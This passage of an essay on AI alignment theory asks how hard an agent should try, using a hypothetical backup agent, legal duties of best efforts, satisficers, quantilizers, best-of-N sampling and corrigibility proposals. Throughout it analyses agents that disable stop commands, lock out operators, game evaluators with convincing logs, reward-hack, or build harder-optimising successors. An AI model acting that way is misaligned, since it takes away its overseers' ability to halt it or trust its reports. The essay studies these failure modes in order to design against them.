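An agent that applied the maximising reading accurately wouldn't slacken like this. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that a self-modifying AI, one that can change how it thinks, ought to end up at a *reflective equilibrium*, in which it plans its own planning. He doesn't elaborate, but the backup agent can illustrate the idea. Suppose its goal is to have the plan that makes a copy most probable. The best planning method is whichever one finds that plan, and the best way to choose a method leads to the same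 plan. Further reflection gives the agent no reason to change what it does, so it makes the same twelve passes as the outcome agent.

That argument depends on the standard being accurate rather than on the agent being a machine. Software that could bend the standard it used to judge its own effort would have the lottery player's problem. Yudkowsky's claim about people rests on everyday observation rather than experiments, though most readers will recognise it.

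He ends by advising people to win or fail rather than try their best. This may be good advice for people, who often ask too little of themselves. But a capable agent given this as its final goal would be an outcome agent, and so would have reason to check endlessly and to keep the operator away.

### When a small effort is enough

Stuart Armstrong objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion in the comments on the essay. When he was younger, he tried being a historian and failed, and tried being a mathematician and succeeded. He could have put more into history by giving up sleep and every distraction, but he thinks that would have been dumb. He argues that "superficial trying is exactly what is called for" when something is hard and not that important.

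Armstrong is right, but an agent doesn't need an attempt goal to behave this way if it has other things to care about. Suppose a complete copy is worth 0.01 to the outcome agent instead of 1, and each pass still subtracts 0.001. The first pass adds an expected 0.009 and the second adds only 0.0009, less than it subtracts, so the agent makes one pass and stops. If the disk is so bad that the first pass has only a 5% chance of working, that pass adds an expected 0.0005, and the agent doesn't start.

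A designer can get a modest effort out of an agent in two ways. She can define a modest attempt and make that the goal, or she can keep the outcome goal and give it a modest weight against everything else the agent values. The second way adjusts better to circumstances, since the agent works harder when a little more work would help a lot. But the designer must get all the other weights right, because a low weight on the copy won't protect colleagues' files if the agent places no value on them.

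Another commenter, speaking as a mechanical engineer, gave a different reason to hold back. Engineers fit machines with trips that stop them when a part meets too much force. He advises setting the trips low, so that if a switch is hard to flip, the machine stops and signals a fault. You can then wiggle or oil the switch and try again, provided you haven't broken it. He also tries things to learn from how they fail. An early failure does little harm to the backup agent's work if a person can fix the disk, but an agent that treats every failure as something to overcome may break the machine before anyone can help.

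### The attempt is an outcome too

Attempt goals have a more general problem. Carrying out the backup routine is itself an outcome, which we can call B. An agent whose final goal is to have carried out the routine succeeds only if B comes about, so it is an outcome agent with B in place of A. It has a reason to prevent anyone from halting it before the routine is finished, to delete a colleague's files if the spare disk is too full for the routine to run, and to check again if it isn't sure that it completed every step.

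If a designer changes the goal so that the agent only has to *try* to carry out the routine, the agent still has an outcome to protect. "That I try to carry out the routine" is another outcome, C, and the agent now has a reason to protect its chance of bringing about C. However many times the designer repeats this change, the agent will have a reason to protect some new outcome. This regress is an inference from the definitions and does not appear in any source that the argument draws on.

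The regress matters less when the attempt is shorter. Suppose the 5% chance of a halt is spread evenly over the two hours. The chance of a halt is then about 0.4% during a ten-minute routine and about 0.04% during the one minute it takes to issue a copy command. An agent that places even a small value on leaving the operator in control won't lock her out to avoid such a small risk.

But if the agent wants to make an attempt every night for a year, a 5% chance of a permanent halt at the start reduces its expected number of attempts by about 18, just as it reduces the outcome agent's expected number of copies by the same amount. So the designer has gained nothing by changing the goal from making the copy to attempting it.

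A rule about how to act at each step avoids the regress. Someone who wants to tell as many truths as possible has a reason to stay awake and to fight off anyone who tries to silence him. The rule "never lie" gives him neither reason, because he can fall asleep or be silenced without breaking it.

The backup agent's rule might be "while you are running, take the next step of the routine." Formally, the rule gives a set R(s) of permitted actions in the current state s, and the agent picks one. The rule doesn't rank future states. When the agent can either copy the next file or disable the stop command, only copying the file complies. Disabling the command would let the agent comply more often later, but the rule doesn't require it to comply as often as possible. If the operator halts the agent, the agent hasn't broken the rule, because the rule applies only while it is running.

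A rule about each step can still create the interruption incentive. To apply the rule "While you are running, take whichever action makes a complete copy most probable", the agent has to look ahead to midnight, and it will disable the stop command whenever that helps. To avoid the incentive, a rule has to describe the agent's conduct without referring to the probability of A. Some designers pursue this idea by giving agents preferences about conduct.

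The drawback is that the agent won't prepare. If it notices at nine o'clock that the disk is full, it has no reason to ask for another disk, unless asking is a step in the routine. It also isn't easy to tell whether a trained agent follows the rule or wants to *have followed* it. Both kinds of agent would copy the same files in the same order until they got a chance to prevent a halt, which only the second kind would have a reason to do.

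### Gaming the standard

If an agent's goal is to try, something has to determine what counts as trying, such as a person who reads the logs, a program, or the agent's own judgement. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued against building agents motivated to find plans that this kind of evaluator will rate highly.

Turner imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school, and who can choose whether he will care about working hard or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard. At first, the choice makes no difference. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher, which unconsciously improves her opinion of any plan that involves the gym. A son who cares about her evaluations will start spending time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws in her judgement, and eventually he can get her highest evaluation with some trick that has nothing to do with school. A son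 who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such tricks.

The statistical side of this argument is the *optimiser's curse*. If evaluations contain errors, the option with the highest evaluation is likely to be overrated, and the problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose an evaluator mistakes one worthless plan in 10,000 for a perfect attempt. An agent that considers three plans drawn at random has a 0.03% chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one. If that agent wants the highest rating, it will have no reason to prefer an honest plan.

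Turner objects to agents wanting high evaluations for their own sake, not to evaluation in general. If you think of five things to do today and pick the one that sounds most fun, you are using an evaluator, but you aren't looking for ways to fool it. He also allows developers to use an evaluator in training, as long as the trained agent doesn't end up with that motive. He doesn't recommend outcome goals as the alternative either. He makes the same complaint about an agent that searches every possible plan for the one with the highest expected utility, because some strange plan will exploit a mistake in how its designers wrote the utility function.

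Turner thinks this problem dooms any design in which a superintelligent agent searches for highly rated plans, even if the task is only to plant flowers. That seems too strong when the evaluator only checks whether the agent ran three listed commands and the agent can't alter the check. But the problem is serious for an evaluator that has to recognise a good attempt in all its forms. Turner accepts that the problem can be more or less severe, and that a person choosing between three research projects won't usually go badly wrong. The same is true of a backup agent that considers only a few plans.

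Attempts may also be easier to fake than outcomes. The administrator can test the midnight copy by restoring it on another machine. But she has to judge the attempt largely by what the agent did and wrote, and an agent that wants a good rating will write what it expects her to rate well. Yudkowsky's lottery player deceives himself in a similar way when he invents a worse plan to prove that his own is the best.

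### How lawyers measure effort

Courts often have to decide whether someone who failed had tried hard enough. French lawyers distinguish an *obligation de résultat*, a duty to produce a result, from an *obligation de moyens*, a duty to use suitable means. Article 5.1.4 of the UNIDROIT principles makes the same distinction, and it defines the effort required as what a reasonable person would make in the same circumstances. Article 5.1.5 covers how to decide which duty a contract contains.

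Fontaine's draft commentary on these rules, *Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*, gives examples of both duties. A distributor who promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000 has failed to perform, unless an event such as a natural disaster excuses the shortfall. A distributor who promises only its best efforts to expand sales must take the steps a reasonable distributor would, such as advertising and visiting customers. What is reasonable depends on the product, the market, the competition and the firm's size and experience.

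One of the factors in article 5.1.5 is the normal risk of failure. Fontaine writes that if 22% of a space agency's past launches have failed, nobody can expect it to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit. The agency only has to take the care that such launches require. Delivering 20 tons of steel on 30 June carries no special risk, so the supplier has to deliver it, not just try to. The contract's wording also matters. A builder who promises to "try to complete the work" by 31 December has a duty of best efforts, while one who promises that the work will be complete by then has to meet the deadline.

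One contract can contain both duties. In Fontaine's example, a firm repairing a machine may owe best efforts for the repair as a whole but have to guarantee that it replaces certain parts. Similarly, an administrator might ask the backup agent to try to make a copy but insist that the original database be intact at midnight. The second part is an outcome goal, which the agent can normally meet by leaving the database alone.

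The legal standard excludes both the weakest and the most demanding readings of "try". A distributor that places a single advertisement hasn't used its best efforts, and one that declines to bankrupt itself for a few more sales presumably has. Under the principle for international trade stated in Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings* (2016), the effort required also depends on the nature of the contract and the interests of the parties. Unlike the backup agent's routine, best efforts have no steps written down in advance. In a dispute, a judge or arbitrator works out afterwards what the steps should have been.

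### States that have to try

The same distinction applies to governments. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took over Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. In a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (2007) had to decide what the duty to prevent genocide requires. It held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide as far as possible, but can't have a duty to succeed whatever the circumstances.

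The means reasonably available to a state depend on how much influence it has over the people likely to commit genocide, which varies with such things as its distance from the events and its political links to those involved. The state may use only means that international law permits. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The court found Serbia in breach, noting that the government in Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Genocide Convention and could hardly have been unaware of the risk.

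The maximising reading doesn't specify which means an agent may use, and the limit to lawful means addresses this weakness. A state that could prevent a genocide only by breaking international law doesn't fail in its duty by holding back. Similarly, a backup agent under such a standard wouldn't have to disable the stop command, because it has no permission to do so, and so disabling it isn't among the means available to it.

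The court also ruled that a state can't defend itself by showing that its best efforts would have failed anyway, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where each alone would not. A state can't use the lottery player's reasoning as a defence either, since it doesn't get to decide for itself how little it can do.

Oddly, though, a state breaches this duty only if genocide actually happens.

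| | Genocide happens | Genocide doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| The state used all reasonable means | No breach | No breach |
| The state could have acted but did nothing | Breach | No breach |

This duty of effort isn't quite an attempt goal. A state that does nothing to prevent genocide breaches the duty only if a genocide takes place, whereas an agent with an attempt goal fails if it does nothing, even if a colleague makes the copy. The rule makes sense for deciding who owes reparations, since without a genocide there is nothing to repair. But it would be a poor goal for an agent, because one that cared only about avoiding a breach could do nothing whenever somebody else was likely to do the work.

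The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) applies the distinction to climate treaties. Under the Paris Agreement, each state has to prepare, communicate and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions, which is an obligation of result. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct. As *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* explains, a state has to make its best efforts to achieve what its plan promises, but it doesn't have to guarantee success. The court calls this standard stringent, and a state's capabilities are a key factor in setting it.

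An agent with a duty to have a plan may do what Yudkowsky warned about, and get a plan but forget what it was for. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the court addresses this when it discusses an earlier climate treaty that requires certain states to adopt policies against climate change. The policies have to be able to achieve the required goal, and a state that adopts them as a mere formality hasn't met its obligation. The court adds that the line between conduct and result isn't always sharp, and that neither kind of obligation is automatically more demanding. That fits the backup model, where an attempt goal can require anything from one command to twelve passes.

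### Judging an AI agent's effort

In all these legal cases, someone other than the party who made the effort decides whether it was good enough, and a court needs evidence to do so. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the party that asserts a fact must establish it. The court required proof "at a high level of certainty" that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, and it gave special attention to evidence from people directly involved whom experienced judges had cross-examined.

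To judge her backup agent in this way, an administrator would have to adapt several parts of the legal standard. She would need a record of what the agent did, kept on a system it can't write to, because she couldn't verify a log that the agent controls. She would also need to know what the agent knew, or could have found out, about the state of the disk, and what it was allowed to use. Without a list of what was allowed, she couldn't tell whether an agent that left a colleague's computer alone was respecting a limit or not trying hard enough.

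The hardest part is comparing the agent with a reasonable person of the same kind. There is no settled idea of a reasonable AI agent, but an AI system is easier to compare with its peers than a distributor is. The administrator could start 100 copies of the agent, and some other systems of similar ability, from the same state with the same faulty disk. If 90 of them try a second disk after the first error and hers didn't, that is evidence that it fell short. She should also expect more from a more capable system, just as Fontaine expects more from a firm that a client chose for its expertise.

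But an average can be a bad standard. If every comparable system has learned to give up after one error, an agent that does the same is average. Contract law has a similar problem with the quality of goods and services, and the rule that Fontaine discusses requires quality to be reasonable as well as average, so that nobody can rely on the low standards of a poor market. In his example, a company orders its anniversary banquet from a famous Parisian restaurant because the local cooking is mediocre, so the restaurant can't serve food of average local quality. Similarly, someone has to decide what a good attempt would look like, as well as find out what most agents do.

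A court usually judges an attempt after it is over, but an agent that knows how the administrator will judge its attempt can plan for her judgement from the start. If it wants to pass her review, Turner's argument applies to it, and a more detailed standard may just give it more to imitate. She can make imitation harder by choosing at random which nights to review, and by restoring the copy herself whenever the log describes a success. She can also test the agent with a disk she knows is faulty and compare its report with what she knows.

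## Proposed designs that ask for less than guaranteed success

Since an agent can game a standard of effort, some researchers have tried instead to build restraint into how it chooses plans. The agent might take any plan that is good enough rather than look for the surest one, or it might weigh its actions along the way as well as the outcome.

### Satisficers

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. If a complete copy is worth 1 and the level is 0.95, the backup agent can stop after two passes, which give an expected utility of 0.99. The design is meant to remove the pressure to keep checking. A satisficer accepts the same plans as an attempt agent on the threshold reading for a goal like this one.

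The trouble is that twelve passes also reach 0.95, and so does a plan that takes over every computer in the office. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes the point more general by considering a satisficer that can rewrite its own code. For any utility function U,

E(U if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U if a satisficer of U exists)

because the maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its level, it can also reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to carry out the strategy. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to finish. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.)

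Several readers objected that this allows the agent to become a maximiser but gives it no reason to. They were right about satisficers that can already reach their level, and Armstrong agreed that such an agent is indifferent between its acceptable plans. Something else must then determine which plan it chooses, and the satisficing rule doesn't specify what. The LessWrong index *Satisficer* lists a 2015 post by Armstrong titled "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

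Sometimes a satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself. One commenter imagined Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximiser, she would turn down the nine and get ten, so she would expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. She can reach an expected nine only by becoming a maximiser or committing in advance to act like one.

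An agent that needs an *expected* nine paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which is silly. A designer could rule out that gamble by capping the value of each result at nine, but an agent that maximises the capped value would go back to over-verifying. Requiring expected utility to stay above the level also fails because, as Armstrong points out, the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off to avoid receiving bad news. The backup agent declined a test at 11.55 for the same reason.

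### Painting one car pink

Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, uses the term *mild optimisation* for a property that designers might want in an agent and that a satisficer does not guarantee. If you ask a mildly optimising agent to paint one car pink, it paints one car pink and stops. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes this property but does not yet give a procedure for achieving it.

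Mild optimisation differs from having little effect on the world. A designer might tell the agent to paint the car while changing as little else as possible, but an agent that optimises hard for this will look for strange ways to bring its side effects closer to zero. If the designer's measure of side effects has a subtle flaw, the agent may find it. So Arbital recommends combining a small goal, a penalty for side effects, and an agent that optimises mildly for both.

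The main worry is that a mild agent may build another agent that isn't mild. Arbital compares this to a very capable person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work because that takes less effort. Limiting the agent's own effort doesn't prevent this. On a small scale, the backup agent could write a one-line script that repeats the copy until the chance of error is zero, leaving the excessive checking to the script.

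Arbital describes satisficing as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also of others, including maximising. A mild agent would have to count the optimisation done by anything it builds as part of its own. It could then build a successor as mild as itself, but not one that optimises harder. Arbital leaves open how to measure this optimisation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the basic idea with a theoretical result about agents that pursue a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. According to the paper, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on present performance however little information is available,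 provided that some of the policies available without the information are better than others. The proof establishes that such a proxy exists, but not how to write one or how tight the limit should be.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more definite rule. A *quantilizer* with fraction q works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution D over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
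2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by probability under D.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to D.

If q is 1, the agent imitates ordinary behaviour. As q approaches 0, it takes the best action that has any chance of occurring under D. For values in between, it does better than ordinary behaviour without acting too strangely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function omits the harm of a crash. A maximiser might cause a crash, but a quantilizer is unlikely to if ordinary traders hardly ever do.

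A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the rule, although the paper uses it to explain a problem with training. A system can produce three outputs, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score is right about the two common outputs and wrong about the rare one, which it puts first. Quantilizing on that score gives these results:

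| Fraction q | Chance of the rare bad output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

A little selection helps, because it removes the mediocre common output. Too much selection leaves only the bad one.

### The bound on harm

In the table, the chance of the bad output is 2% divided by q until it reaches 100%. The same idea gives a general guarantee. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action above the cut-off has its ordinary probability D(a) scaled up by 1/q, so that the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off gets at most that much, and an action below it gets nothing. So for every action,

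Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative but may be unknown to the designer. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the ordinary behaviour it samples from. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer is therefore at most 100 times as harmful, on average, as that behaviour.

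Suppose that one in a million ordinary ways of making the backup destroys the original database, at a cost of $1 million. Ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of $1 a night, and the quantilizer has an expected cost of at most $100. A maximiser has no such limit, because if the destructive plan gets the highest score, the maximiser chooses it every time, at a cost of $1 million a night.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe ordinary behaviour is. If one ordinary plan in 100 destroys the database, multiplying that probability by 100 gives certainty, so the bound allows the agent to destroy it every night. The quantilizer protects against harmful plans that are much rarer than q.

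A quantilizer also limits how often it uses brilliant plans. If only one person in a billion would think of the best backup method, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses it at most once in ten million nights. Taylor argues that this loss is acceptable because no other rule with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. Arbital explains the rule by imagining an adversary who can make some outcomes terrible, as long as ordinary behaviour remains tolerable on average. The adversary can ruin any single unusual plan, so the agent should spread its probability across many plans.

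### When the guarantee fails

The derivation assumes that no action has a hidden benefit. Carey (*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, 2019) shows that the bound changes if hidden benefits are possible and disappears if they are unlimited. Suppose half of ordinary actions do $1,000 of good that the utility function omits, and the other half do $1,000 of harm that it also omits. Ordinary behaviour breaks even on average. But if the harmful actions score slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only those and loses $1,000 each time, even though the original bound, 1/q times the average loss from ordinary behaviour, is zero. When hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

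Carey also trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations and tested them in three simulated games where a simple score was a poor guide to good play. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, so a standard learning agent leaned and fell over. In another, a pinball agent could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

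The quantilizers beat the score-maximising agents on true performance in all three games. With q = 0.01, the hopping quantilizer also did much better than a plain imitator, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, which wasn't where quantilizing worked best. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results.

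A designer also has to find a suitable D. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. It also warns that lowering q is tempting because performance seems to improve, but the risk increases until the agent fails, possibly all at once. In the example with three outputs, lowering q from 1 to 0.5 improves true quality, and a designer who saw only the score would have no reason to stop there.

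Long tasks make this worse. If the backup agent quantilizes each of twelve decisions separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of decisions can become up to 10¹² times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. Quantilizing once over complete plans for the evening limits the factor to 10, but the agent then has far more plans to compare. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

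Quantilizers partly address the worry that an agent will build a maximiser to do its work. If people hardly ever do this, D gives the action a tiny probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. Arbital describes this as the important idea in the design. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The bound keeps a rare action fairly rare, and offers little protection once people routinely build powerful optimisers.

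*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the earlier theorems about power and shuffled rewards to other ways of choosing, including quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. A uniform distribution is a poor choice of D because it makes bizarre outcomes as likely as normal ones. The result is a good reason to base D on what people do.

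### Choosing the best of many samples

Developers use a simpler relative of quantilizing with language models. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N answers, another model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The chosen answer is always one of the N samples, so its expected harm is at most N times that of a single sample. By this measure, best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. (This comparison is an inference from the two definitions.)

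In the example with three outputs, the average true quality is 0.74 with one sample and 0.84 with five. With 100 samples, the system returns the bad output 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.47. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern as a common trend in earlier research, with performance rising and then falling as the number of samples grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as this pattern, in which the true reward falls past some threshold of selection while the proxy continues to rise.

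One remedy is *soft* best-of-N, which picks at random among the samples but favours those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of their tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by about 8–9 points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best on both safety and success under every kind of scoring error, and the paper describes the remedy as modest. These results give some practical support for mild selection, though someone still has to choose how mild it should be.

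### Aiming at a target

A satisficer will accept far more than it needs, while an *aspiration-based* agent has a target and no reason to exceed it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) defines the target as a set of acceptable values, and the agent has to make the expected total fall within it. The target can cover several measures at once. For example, the administrator might ask for between one and two copies and between 20 and 60 minutes of network use. The agent never combines these measures into one score, so it can't trade more network time for more copies.

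To plan, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected total it could reach after each possible action. If the target is a single number, it then picks one action that allows an expected total at or below the target and another that allows one at or above it, and randomises between them. Suppose an agent wants four apples, and the shop sells them in packs of three. It buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3, so the expected number is 3 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 4. In a longer task, it adjusts the target after each step and repeats the calculation.

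The agent comes home with three apples or six, never four. That is fine for apples, but an acceptable average can come from unacceptable outcomes. People working on the design give the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could hit the target in expectation by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Many policies usually meet a target, whereas very few typically achieve a maximum. The designer can therefore choose, among the policies that meet the target, ones that vary less, change less of the environment or avoid extreme actions. This is an advantage over maximising, though much of the safety then depends on those extra criteria.

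A target also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to avoid interruption. Like the threshold agent, an agent with a high target may be unable to reach it without making interruption less likely. The design also relies on programmers to write the decision rule by hand and supply a good model of the world. Training a large neural network end to end doesn't guarantee that it will follow any such rule.

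### Preferences about the course of action

All of these agents can still judge plans purely by how things turn out. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes that an agent also have preferences about other things, including what happens while it acts. In his sketch, the agent assesses how well each plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two assessments and picks a plan.

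Byrnes wants to avoid agents that care only about the distant future, which have an incentive to resist interruption. An agent that prefers to keep humans in control rates a plan to remove its operator lower because of what the plan involves, even if nobody could tell afterwards. The agent also has a reason, which a satisficer lacks, not to rewrite itself or build an uncontrollable successor, since plans to do either score badly on human control.

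One critic replied that these preferences are still about consequences, because what happens during a plan is as much a part of the physical world as what happens afterwards. Byrnes largely accepted this as a point about wording. He had called them preferences over *trajectories*, meaning whole histories of the world, but now prefers to call them preferences about anything other than future states. A rule such as "don't turn left right now" is one example.

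The same critic cited a finding by Alex Turner that preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. This happens because the agent keeps running in most of its possible histories. If the backup agent has two choices every ten minutes from ten until midnight, it has 2¹² = 4,096 possible histories in which it keeps running, and one in which it shuts down at ten. If we assign values to these histories at random, the best one almost certainly involves staying on. But Byrnes proposes a specific preference, for human control, rather than a random one, and an agent that had it would rank the thousands of histories in which it locks out the operator near the bottom.

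It is harder to say what that preference should be. Suppose the agent prefers histories in which the operator presses the off switch and the agent turns off to those in which she presses it and nothing happens. If it ranks histories without a press highest, it has a reason to talk her out of pressing, and if it ranks obeying highest, it has a reason to make her press. We want it to be true that the agent *would* turn off if she pressed, even if she never does. Byrnes replied that the ranking could also penalize manipulation, but then the designer has to define manipulation.

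Another critic complained that the proposal was too vague to assess, and asked for a small worked model that expressed the preference mathematically. Researchers at MIRI had tried and failed to formalise agents that accept correction. Byrnes answered that people manage to pursue fuzzy ideas like "going to the football game" without a formal definition. He also said that he was rebutting an argument that this approach was doomed, not presenting a finished plan, and he has since become somewhat more sceptical of it. His reply seems fair, but the sketch doesn't specify how much weight the agent should give the preference when it conflicts with making paperclips.

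A weight that stops the backup agent from locking out its operator for the sake of one copy may not stop it when a year of backups is at risk. Two papers from 2025 avoid this problem by ranking values strictly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that adding a fixed value for shutting down to task performance can't work, because whether shutdown is good depends on whether the person wants it. If people usually don't want to shut the agent down, an agent that learns from their choices will learn that staying on is better. The paper recommends a *lexicographic* utility, which compares options on the first value and uses the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words.

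*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise ranks safety values, such as accepting shutdown, above performance on the task, so an agent can't justify disabling the stop command by making more backup copies. The paper proves that if an agent learns each value with a small error and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates a safety requirement stays within a limit. But strict ranking can also lead to a form of over-verification. If the agent can always do slightly better on its first value, it may never act on the second, and may keep delaying the backup to make the operator's control a little more certain.

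### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simpler condition that doesn't mention human control. He defines a trajectory as a possible life of the agent, ending when somebody shuts it down. The agent may prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

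It wouldn't be enough for the agent to value a short life and a long one exactly equally, because a tiny improvement to the long one would then make it prefer to stay on. Thornley compares the lack of preference he wants to choosing ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though you prefer mint with the chips to mint without. Philosophers call such preferences *incomplete*. Thornley's agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much one of them is improved.

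With some further conditions, he derives a rule he calls *Neutrality+*. Roughly, an agent following it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. The agent acts as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

Suppose the backup agent can spend some of its time interfering with the stop command.

| | Leaves the stop command alone | Interferes with it |
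|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a copy if halted | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a copy if not halted | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Overall chance of a copy | 0.949 | 0.980 |

An ordinary outcome agent compares the values in the last row, so it interferes. Thornley's agent compares those in the two middle rows. Interfering gains it nothing if a halt comes and loses it 0.009 otherwise, so it doesn't interfere with the command. A threshold agent would behave in much the same way if its threshold applied to the probability of a copy given that nobody halts it.

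Thornley thinks that the agent wouldn't resist shutdown at random, even though it chooses at random between lives of different lengths. Resisting usually shifts the odds between lengths rather than swapping one definite length for another, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ won't give up anything to shift those odds. In the table, resisting would take time away from copying.

Critics also worry about *money pumps*, sequences of trades in which an agent with incomplete preferences ends up paying for something it could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might fill the gaps in its preferences and start caring about shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid being pumped by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but he points out that a designer only needs it to be possible.

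He and several colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained simple agents to choose in this way by rewarding them less for repeatedly picking the same length. That is encouraging, though simple agents can do little to resist being switched off.

Thornley's condition is designed only to ensure that we can switch an agent off. His own example of a misaligned agent wants paperclips, and until somebody switches it off, it can check its work endlessly and take over its colleagues' computers. An agent that ignores its chances of survival may also be careless. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, an agent running on a laptop has no reason to spend even a moment plugging it in. Thornley presents the idea as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents want what we want or reliably dislike resisting shutdown.

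### Trying to do what someone wants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses trying as a standard for judging an AI, as with Aristotle's doctor, and doesn't recommend it as the AI's goal. In 2018 he defined an AI as *aligned* with a person H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Such an AI can still have an outcome as its own goal, namely that H gets what she wants.

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for a person, H. The assistant may buy apples because they think H likes them, when she prefers oranges. By his definition the assistant is still aligned, because they are trying to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. The same is true if they misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. Knowing more would make them better at helping H without making them more aligned.

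The definition thus separates motive from competence. Suppose two backup agents leave the administrator without a copy. One wanted to give her what she asked for but misread the disk's error messages, while the other wanted only a log that looked good. The first needs better information or more skill, but more skill would only help the second produce more convincing logs.

This also helps determine how hard the agent should try. The administrator wants a copy, but she doesn't want the agent to lock her out of the building to make one. An agent that tries to do what she wants has to take both into account, so neither a token effort nor success by any means meets the standard. It should also ask her when it isn't sure, if the question is worth the interruption.

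Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended the division in a comment. He argued that an AI that is trying to help us may still make mistakes, but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He contrasted this with the more usual division, where we first define the behaviour we want and then work out how to produce it, and either half can fail disastrously.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, objected that the division makes some urgent problems look like mere matters of competence. A well-meaning AI could damage the wants it is trying to serve. It might give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt, offer them irresistible entertainments, or persuade them in good faith of a false moral argument. People might then want something terrible, and the AI would try to provide it.

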